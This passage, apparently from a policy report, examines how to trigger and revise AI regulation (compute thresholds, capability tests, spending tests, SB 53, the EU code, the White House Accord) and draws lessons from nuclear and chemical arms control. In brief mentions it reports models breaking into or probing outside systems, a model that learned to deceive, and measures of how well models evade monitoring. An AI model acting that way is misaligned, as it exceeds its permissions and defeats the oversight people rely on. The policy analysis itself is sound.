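A fixed threshold therefore catches unremarkable models as budgets grow and misses worrying capabilities as algorithms improve. Legislators who fear a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, should lower the threshold as algorithms improve, because the ability is just as dangerous when it takes less compute to achieve. Those who fear the unknown abilities of the newest models should raise it as the largest training runs grow. In Epoch AI's main projection for 2030, only about 11 notable models a year are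 within a factor of ten of the largest training run. A threshold defined that way would give a regulator a manageable number to examine, but it would also release a model from scrutiny simply because someone had trained a larger one.

### Computation at the time of use

OpenAI released the first version of o1 in September 2024, about two weeks before the veto of SB 1047. The company had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length before answering, and the model did better the longer it reasoned. Many people had instead expected a model with far more training compute than GPT-4. The much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. A few months later another small model, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in both subjects.

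A trained model needs about two operations per parameter for each token it produces. For the 400-billion-parameter model above, a 500-token answer takes 4 × 10¹⁴ operations. If the model first reasons for 50,000 tokens, the answer takes about a hundred times as many. None of this counts as training compute, and the customer may decide how much compute to use long after the developer has finished training. A customer can also run hundreds of small models in parallel on parts of one task, and each still counts as a small model under the threshold, regardless of what they can do together.

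### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend thresholds as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, without claiming that compute measures danger. They want regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, argues that compute is fairly easy to define, measure and verify, and that a high threshold automatically spares small developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan's hard cases suggest that compute is harder to define than that, but they matter mostly to developers close to the threshold, since a developer ten times over it is covered however officials count.

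The main advantage of basing a rule on compute is that a regulator can know early how much a model will use, because a developer has to plan a large training run in advance and a government can see who is buying the chips. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators could also roughly predict a new model's capabilities from the scale of its pretraining, but that this becomes harder as progress shifts to other methods. The AI Act uses this early warning by requiring a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's compute threshold, even if training is still under way.

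False alarms from a first filter are acceptable if the next step takes little work, but the filter must not miss many of the models it is meant to find, because nobody will examine those further. Kaplan's figures are therefore a strong argument against 10²⁶ as a filter, but not against compute thresholds in general. They support a lower threshold with light duties, such as reporting the model and testing it. Sacks's objection to a low threshold becomes stronger as the duties become more burdensome.

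### Testing what a model can do

A capability trigger applies to what a model can do, however its developer trained it. The AI Act already contains one, which defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, as the Center for Data Innovation notes, and treats 10²⁵ FLOP as grounds for presuming that a model has them. The think tank wants Congress to have federal officials develop a definition based on the capabilities that matter to the risks. Such a definition could last, because a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is as dangerous if it was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP as with 10²⁶.

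The tests don't last nearly as long. Ho and colleagues observe that most AI benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning the best models score so high that their scores no longer separate them. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index also grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two before, according to *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Kinniment and colleagues report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. A regulator relying on tests would need to budget for replacing them continually.

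Test results also arrive late, because nobody can fully test a model before it exists. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect dangerous properties to emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. They see a worse problem in the incentives, since a developer can avoid a law that applies only to models known to be dangerous if it doesn't investigate its own. Legislators could remove much of that incentive by requiring tests of every model above a low compute threshold. Legislators would still need independent testers, since a developer could comply by running a weak test.

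In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed comparing models by pretraining loss, which developers can measure earlier (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A more efficient algorithm lowers the loss without using more compute, so this measure captures some of the progress that a compute threshold misses.

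Pretraining loss does not capture what happens after pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) summarises Kaplan's data, which include three successive versions of Claude Sonnet with almost the same pretraining loss. They scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. Companies also measure loss on different texts, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Kaplan warns that limiting only pretraining could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. Anthropic's alternative combines tests of the finished model with measures of how well it can evade monitoring and how much of the work of building new AI systems is done by AI.

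### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose to regulate each large AI developer as a whole. Their sample text covers a company if it spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI last year, or plans to this year. They compare AI developers with banks, which regulators supervise as a whole because a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it seldom becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

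A rule that attaches to a company can cover dangers that don't come from a single model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might use a powerful model only in-house. Two of its models could be dangerous in combination, for example if one is a capable agent without specialist biological knowledge and the other has that knowledge but is a weak agent. A rule that applies to each model separately could miss all of these.

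The regulator mainly needs to see companies' accounts, which they keep anyway. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Much of that pays for serving customers, but at that rate the company would pass the $1 billion test if only a fortieth of its spending went to research. The test would then cover Anthropic, which developed the Claude models that fell below 10²⁶.

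Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending trigger to need updating much less often than a compute threshold, since companies change more slowly than models. The set of leading companies probably does change slowly, but this is less true of their spending. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023, so a $1 billion trigger might not have covered it that year, depending on its other research costs. As spending rises across the industry, the trigger will cover more companies. That matters less than it would for a compute threshold, because a company with a billion dollars for research can afford to comply.

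The more serious gap in a company test is that it would miss developers who spend little. If training costs fall as fast as the higher estimates suggest, what took $1 billion of computation would take about $16 million two years later. The test would cover whoever developed a dangerous capability first but miss those who reproduced it more cheaply. This hardly matters for dangers that only the newest models pose, but it matters a great deal for help with biological weapons.

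State laws use revenue instead of research spending. California reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, and New York amended its law to use the same figure. Revenue is easy to check, but it is a weaker indicator of what a company is building. Safe Superintelligence, a startup founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without selling a product. A secret government programme has no revenue and won't publish its research budget.

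California's law also applies only to developers that meet both tests, so a company whose models all stay below 10²⁶ is exempt however much it earns. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention the option of joining two tests with "or". A law that applied to any developer above either a compute or a spending threshold would cover a large company with compute-efficient models as well as a small company that had trained one very large model.

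### Regulating the use

Use-based rules apply to what someone does with a system, such as screening job applicants or deciding on loans. They suit harms that depend on the setting, because a developer can't know how every employer will use its model. The definition of the harm can also stay the same through many generations of models, since discrimination in hiring is the same wrong whichever technology causes it. However, the regulator has to observe thousands of organisations instead of a handful of developers.

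Use-based rules can also apply very broadly. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that made decisions with a material effect on someone's access to work, credit, health care and other services. On a literal reading, a company that advertised a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because an algorithm chose who saw the advertisement. But the bill was unusually broad. The EU's ban on nudification apps is also use-based, and it burdens hardly any legitimate businesses.

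The other problem is that some dangers arise before anyone uses the model or in ways the user can't detect, and narrower drafting can't solve it. A bank can check whether a lending system treats applicants fairly, but it has little chance of discovering that the underlying model learned during training to deceive people. A rule on lending or hiring doesn't apply when someone steals a model's weights. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack is already breaking the law and won't comply with a requirement to file an impact assessment.

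Because each trigger misses something different, legislators can attach different duties to different triggers, as Anthropic's draft bill does. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the bill would cover models at 10²⁵ FLOP, but the government could block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The low compute threshold burdens developers less if crossing it leads mainly to reporting and testing, and the high threshold for blocking a model protects them from arbitrary bans. But an imminent risk is hard to prove for a model that nobody has released yet, and if the developer plans to publish the weights, the government has to prove it before publication.

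## Writing binding rules that can be revised quickly

Whichever trigger a legislature chooses, the rule will soon need adjusting. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon of the best models grows about tenfold in a year, so even a rule that officials revise annually would apply to very different models each time. No legislature can pass a new statute that often, but it can put the lasting part of a rule in the statute and let someone who can act sooner update the rest.

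### Ways to change a rule without a new statute

To make binding rules quick to revise, legislators usually write a broad duty into law and let an agency fill in the details. The AI Act lets the European Commission change the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold by a "delegated act", which takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states object within three months, or six if they ask for more time. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner's bill S. 5061 would give the federal standards agency NIST 90 days to create a board that sets technical thresholds, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. In *The 30-Day problem*, Enow favours standing expert bodies of this kind that work within limits set by elected representatives.

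American agencies usually take a year or more to make a rule, for the reasons Dickinson gives. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so Congress has to say plainly what it is delegating. The agency also has to be capable enough to use that power. If it can't match the salaries at AI companies, it may end up relying on those companies for technical advice.

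Technical standards are more detailed than an agency's rules. Committees of engineers write them by consensus, which often takes years, as it has for the AI Act. Large companies can spare more staff for these committees than small firms or consumer groups, so they have more influence over the standards.

A code of practice can be quicker. Regulators, outside experts and companies agree on what a legal duty means in practice, and they can revise the code without going back to the legislature. The EU's code for general-purpose models took about ten months to write. Companies can weaken a code during drafting, especially if they can credibly threaten not to sign.

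Some laws instead require each developer to write, publish and follow its own safety plan. The developer can revise the plan within days, and it knows its models better than any official does. But the developer can also write a plan so weak or vague that following it changes nothing.

Review clauses require officials to re-examine a rule by a set date, but the review may end in a report that nobody acts on. An expiry clause forces a decision, because the rule lapses unless the legislature renews it. But sometimes the legislature fails to renew a rule it still wants. A 2015 US law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks lapsed on 30 September 2025 during a budget deadlock, despite support in both parties, and Congress revived it only temporarily that November.

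Under a licensing system, a developer needs an agency's approval before releasing a model, and the agency can change its conditions with each new licence. But approval can be slow. The US Food and Drug Administration aims to decide on a standard application for a new drug in ten months, long enough for the time horizon to grow about sevenfold. An overstretched agency may also leave the checking to the applicant. American aviation officials let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

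Outside auditors can update their tests between one audit and the next. In September 2026, California prepared for such audits with two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The usual weakness is that the audited company pays the auditor. Arthur Andersen, which approved the accounts of the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001, earned more from Enron for consulting than for auditing. Without a standard to check against, auditors can also only confirm that a company followed its own plan.

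Dickinson prefers liability for harm, which leaves judges to update the rules. Nobody has to predict the technology, but a case can take years, and developers learn little in advance from a "duty of care" about what to do. New EU rules extend strict liability for defective products to software, including AI, sold from 9 December 2026. In the United States, Florida is seeking more than compensation. Lau and colleagues describe its attempt to have a court bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, an order that would give the judge a role much like a licensing agency's.

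### Pausing a rigid law

Mario Draghi, the Italian economist, has called for a pause on the AI Act. Thibault Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, replies in The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* that a delay would not make the law any less rigid. He objects that nobody continuously monitors the Act's effects, that delegated acts are slow and often political in practice, and that every revision has to go through the Commission. He proposes collecting machine-readable data on outcomes and setting thresholds that would trigger a revision, such as a number of reported incidents or a level of compliance costs for small companies.

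The Digital Omnibus partly supports Schrepel's argument, since companies facing the postponed high-risk duties will be no better off in December 2027 if the standards are late again. The Commission had proposed a more adaptive timetable, with the duties starting only after it confirmed that the standards and guidance were ready, or on a final date if they never were. The Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates because companies can plan around them more easily. Schrepel's argument mostly leaves out this drawback of adaptive rules.

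Revision triggers would also rely on figures from the companies, which have reason to exaggerate their costs and under-report incidents. A rise in reported incidents could mean that the rule is failing or that reporting has improved. Even a reliable trigger only starts a revision, which someone still has to draft and pass. Schrepel's criticism applies more to the high-risk duties than to the rules for general-purpose models, because most of the detail for general-purpose models is in the code of practice.

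### The EU code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Independent experts led about a thousand participants in drafting the EU code and published it in July 2025, ten weeks after the AI Act's deadline. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to models that pose systemic risk. A developer that signs it must define the levels of risk it will not accept, test each model against them, and send the AI Office a report by the time the model reaches the market. In most cases, it must also bring in outside evaluators.

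Signing is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Commission can fine developers under the Act whether or not they signed.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on the developer's own plan. A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and review it every year. If it materially changes the plan, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office and send the office summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The law does not require outside audits.

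A dispute in February 2026 showed the trouble with letting companies write the plans they must follow. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own plan required. OpenAI denied this, saying that the safeguards were meant for a narrower case and that the plan's wording was ambiguous. When the wording is unclear, a company has a good chance of defending its own reading, and it can then revise the text as it likes.

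The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban, cut the penalties by 90% and brought the act close to California's SB 53. The amended act was law in 2026, but developers do not have to comply until 1 January 2027. It creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can issue regulations, a power that SB 53 largely does not grant.

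| | EU code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can revise the details | The AI Office, with experts and companies | The developer for its plan, the legislature for the rest | The developer for its plan, the new office by regulation |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
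| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (under the AI Act) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Kaplan disclosed that most of the year's Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, almost 13 months after the disclosure. At the current pace, the time horizon would have grown about twelvefold by then. An urgency bill could take effect at once but needs a two-thirds majority. The safety plan is the most flexible part of SB 53, but it does not help a regulator here because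 a developer below the threshold doesn't have to write one.

### Federal pre-emption

Congress could override (pre-empt) both state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. In a later legislative framework, the White House asked Congress for pre-emption. In a statement opposing the request, Sen. Mark Warner's office noted that the Senate had rejected the administration's previous attempt 99 to 1.

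In September 2026, Senate negotiators tried a broader bargain that would have overridden state laws but imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), and Congress left for the midterm elections with the state laws still in place.

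Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, wants federal standards to deal with what he calls a patchwork of state laws. State laws on frontier safety differ little so far, because New York adopted most of California's approach, but they could diverge once New York's office writes its own regulations. Having states legislate separately has also given lawmakers a way to revise the rules. A year after its governor vetoed SB 1047, California passed the lighter SB 53, which New York then adapted. If Congress pre-empts these laws with a single statute, the country will lose this way of trying out alternatives, and the federal rule will need its own quick method of revision.

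### The Accord and the bill blocked the same day

PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that in September 2026 several technology executives were calling for regulation while the president and Congress held back. On 29 September, Warner asked the Senate to pass a binding bill, and President Trump signed a voluntary agreement with AI companies.

Warner asked for unanimous consent to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, but Cruz objected, and a single objection blocks such a request (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards for developers, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Frontier developers would have had to write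 safety plans, give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

Cruz thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and wanted a role for "independent judges". Judicial approval would restrain a careless or captured board, but it would also slow down a good one. His objection is weak evidence of what most senators wanted, since they never voted. Opinion also didn't divide strictly by party. Josh Hawley, a Republican, supports mandatory testing of frontier models before release, and another Republican, John Kennedy, had failed to get unanimous consent for a "kill switch" bill two weeks earlier, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

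The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

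*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord's four layers of control. The companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an external auditor to check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The auditor reports to that committee. The Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no legal duty to tell the government anything.

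The Accord had no dates at first. On 3 December the White House announced that the companies would form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by 31 January. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors' work has no deadline.

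If the companies keep to these dates, they will have adopted common controls four months after signing, as fast as China brought in its rules on generative AI. But each company can decide how demanding its controls are. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks already treated it as a success. According to the Accord, its steps may later become law.

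### How well companies keep voluntary commitments

Companies made similar promises to the Biden White House from July 2023, such as testing models before release and protecting their weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on how far their public conduct matched those promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero on this. The researchers relied on public evidence, so a company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it would also have scored badly. Even so, outsiders could not confirm about half of what the companies had promised.

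*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) avoids that problem by using emissions data. It examined Responsible Care, a voluntary programme that American chemical companies set up after the Bhopal disaster in India. Members improved their environmental performance more slowly than companies that had not joined. Like the Accord today, the programme then had no real penalties.

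Companies can also withdraw a promise when it becomes burdensome. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if it could not make a more capable model safe. In February 2026, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, reasoning that stopping alone would let less careful developers take the lead. SB 53 would not have prevented this, because it allows a developer to weaken the plan the law requires as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

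The clear advantage of voluntary action is that companies can move faster than any legislature. In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day. Lau and colleagues report that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and said on 28 September that safety concerns had led it to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, its latest model. But OpenAI could end the restraint just as quickly, and by November it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

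Meta refused to sign the EU code, which is backed by fines under the AI Act, but signed the Accord. This suggests that a voluntary commitment may require little of the companies that sign it.

### The case for binding rules

Binding rules apply to competitors equally, which would address Anthropic's reason for giving up its promise to pause. Lau and colleagues report that four subscribers to AI services have brought a proposed class action alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI broke antitrust law by coordinating their slowdown. Companies would be much safer from such a claim if a statute required them to slow down. Critics reply that a country's rules don't bind developers abroad, which is true of those that neither operate nor sell in that country.

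A binding rule also survives a change of management or commercial pressure. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. But governments also change course. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, less than 15 months later. A statute is harder to undo than an executive order, which is a reason to put the basic duty in a statute even if an agency sets the details.

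Regulators would also learn more under binding rules. In September 2026 AI companies disclosed several incidents in which their models had broken into or probed outside systems, but companies that disclose voluntarily choose what to reveal and when. One objection to compulsory reporting is that the threat of a penalty makes people less candid. To encourage candor in American aviation, NASA collects confidential reports of safety problems, and pilots who report their own mistakes get some protection from punishment. AI legislation could offer similar protection for reports of minor incidents and require companies to report serious ones.

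Even without a binding rule, the government can intervene, as it did in June 2026 when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its best models. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) announced a letter from five Democratic senators who called the administration's treatment of new models unpredictable and its standards for judging them opaque. The senators have a partisan interest in saying so, but a company can plan for a published rule more easily than for a sudden order.

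### The case against

Sacks objects that fixed costs weigh most on small firms. If a law required ten extra staff at $300,000 each, the $3 million cost would be 0.6 per cent of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales, but 30 per cent for one with $10 million. The American state laws largely avoid this problem by exempting smaller companies from their heaviest duties, though small firms that build products on a large developer's model may still pay part of that developer's costs.

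The first version of a rule can be hard to replace because companies hire staff and design procedures around it, which gives them a reason to defend it even after it stops being useful. A state that borrows from another state's law, as New York did from California's, can also copy its mistakes. Delegation and expiry dates reduce this lock-in, but they leave companies less certain about what the law will require in two years. Legislators can limit both problems by fixing the parts that should last, such as the duty to report a serious incident, and leaving the choice of safety tests open.

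Cruz presents AI development as an economic and ideological race with China, in which regulation could make the United States lose its lead. Warner argues in PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026) that the country can have stronger safeguards without losing. How much of its lead the country would lose depends on the rule. If Warner's 45 days of access delayed every release by the full 45 days, the best public American models would have a time horizon about a quarter shorter than without the rule. The delay would often be smaller, because the board could test a model while the company finished its own checks. The gap would not widen, because the company could keep training its next model during the delay. A ten-month licensing process would cut the time horizon of public models to about a seventh of what it would otherwise have been.

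## What earlier controls on dual-use technology achieved

A dual-use technology has civilian uses as well as military or otherwise dangerous ones. Treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons are the best evidence of what happens when states break rules or hide their activities, because states have done both. Encryption and gene research also resemble AI because private companies and university scientists did much of the work, and governments had to decide how far and how fast to restrict it.

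### The Baruch Plan and the 1963 test ban

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines. The American experts behind the idea doubted that inspectors could police nationally owned plants, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material. Under Baruch's plan, no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and refused to give up its veto. The UN's atomic energy commission backed the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet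 support. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

By early 1963 the two countries were discussing a narrower agreement, a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect an underground explosion but could not always distinguish it from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not results from seismology, and that every inspection was also a chance to spy. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the only kind that needed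 intrusive checks.

The United States and the Soviet Union later carried out more than a thousand underground tests. A ban with only three inspections a year might have missed some small explosions, but it would probably have prevented most of those tests.

Detection of nuclear tests has since improved a great deal. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reports that an international network of about 300 sensor stations picked up all six of North Korea's known tests. Better detection removed the technical objection to a complete test ban, but the 1996 treaty for which governments built the network has never entered into force, because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so.

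### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Iraq

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, let the five states that had already tested a bomb keep their weapons, while every other member promised never to acquire any. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that promise through a system called safeguards. Each state without nuclear weapons must report its nuclear material and the sites that hold it, known as declared facilities. Inspectors visit these sites to count and weigh the material, take samples, seal containers and install cameras.

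Nuclear safeguards have worked well at declared facilities. Baker finds no case of a state trying to divert a bomb's worth of material from a site under full safeguards. But the original system was not designed to find undeclared facilities. Its negotiators apparently assumed that intelligence agencies would spot any secret plant, that most countries could not build one, and that no government would let inspectors move freely around its territory.

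Iraq was a member of the treaty and admitted inspectors throughout the 1980s while secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly in buildings next to those the inspectors visited. The full programme came to light only after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in 1991 and the Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers. That June they photographed trucks carrying away calutrons, huge electromagnetic machines for enriching uranium, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. American scientists had used calutrons for the first atomic bombs, and Western analysts had not expected anyone to return to such an old method. Baker judges that Iraq had come close to making a weapon.

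In response, the IAEA's members agreed in 1997 on the Additional Protocol, which each state can choose to accept. States that accept it must report more of their nuclear industry, including factories that make equipment such as centrifuges but handle no nuclear material. Inspectors can also ask to take samples almost anywhere in the country, usually with 24 hours' notice. By the end of June 2025, 144 states had a protocol in force, according to the IAEA. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counts 47 states that had a basic safeguards agreement but no protocol at the end of 2024.

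As far as anyone knows, no state has built a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant while the protocol applied to it. But few states with a protocol have tried to build a bomb, so Baker calls the system nearly untested against such plants. The IAEA has no dependable way to find a hidden site on its own and relies mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies. Its inspectors investigate those tips and produce findings that other governments will believe.

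Even false declarations help inspectors catch cheating, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove than a vague one. In 1992, inspectors found that North Korea had processed more plutonium than it had declared. Diplomacy still failed to stop the programme. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

Iran currently shows the same weakness. It has kept inspectors out of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States attacked in June 2025 since those attacks, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). Its stock of highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade, remains unaccounted for. Iran also hasn't opened an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared in 2025 (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report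 says*, 2026). A second war, which began on 28 February 2026, also hit nuclear sites (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within one month (IAEA, 2025), but by November 2026 inspectors had been unable to check Iran's stock for 17 months. The bombing may also make other governments warier of declaring their sites.

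Even so, far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than people expected. In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President Kennedy feared there might be ten by 1970 and 15 to 20 by 1975. There are nine today. South Africa also built a small arsenal, but dismantled it before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Baker cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while they were members of the treaty, and none acquired one while still a member.

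The treaty doesn't fully explain why proliferation fell short of Kennedy's warning. He had a reason to choose a frightening number, because he was describing what might happen if diplomacy failed. Many countries that could have built a bomb had American or Soviet protection, and others found the project too expensive. Still, proliferation has been slow during the half century the treaty has been in force, even though several members secretly broke it. That is hard to reconcile with the view that cheating makes arms control useless.

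### Chemical weapons

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war but let countries keep them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also bans making and owning them. Members declare their stocks to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors watch the stocks being destroyed. The inspectors also visit commercial plants that make or use chemicals on the convention's lists, under rules that let companies protect trade secrets.

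Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023, 11 years after the treaty's final deadline. No other treaty has eliminated so large a declared arsenal of a whole class of weapon under international inspection.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and foreign ships had taken the last of them away by June 2014. But inspectors found traces of nerve agents that the declaration did not account for, and Syria amended it repeatedly. In April 2017 another sarin attack killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun. International investigators blamed the Syrian government, and Russia, its ally, vetoed the renewal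 of their mandate. Members of the OPCW, the body that oversees the convention, then gave its staff the power to identify attackers, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights.

The hidden weapons became accessible only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026) reports that the new government is working with inspectors to destroy previously undeclared weapons. The OPCW has confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work in Syria since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026) describes the destruction of a first chemical missile in November. The OPCW had restored the country's rights in July, according to *OPCW restores Syria's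 rights and privileges with broad international support* (Eyon, 2026). Hammoud, Shatta and Eyon write for Syria's state news agency, and the new government benefits from exposing the old one, but the OPCW's confirmation that the bombs were destroyed doesn't rely on the government's account.

The inspectors had therefore been right to doubt the declaration for more than a decade, but they could do little about it while Assad ruled. The convention allows any member to demand a "challenge inspection" at short notice anywhere in another member's territory, but no member has ever done so. A government that demands one may have to reveal its intelligence sources, and it will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing.

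Small quantities of chemical weapons are even harder to find than Syria's bombs. In September 2017 the OPCW announced that Russia had destroyed all of its declared chemical weapons, nearly 40,000 tonnes. Six months later somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England with Novichok, a nerve agent of Soviet design. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it. The convention has removed stockpiles large enough for a major war, but it can't stop a state from keeping enough poison for an assassination. How much that matters for AI depends on whether a small violation could do as much damage as a large one.

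### Biological weapons

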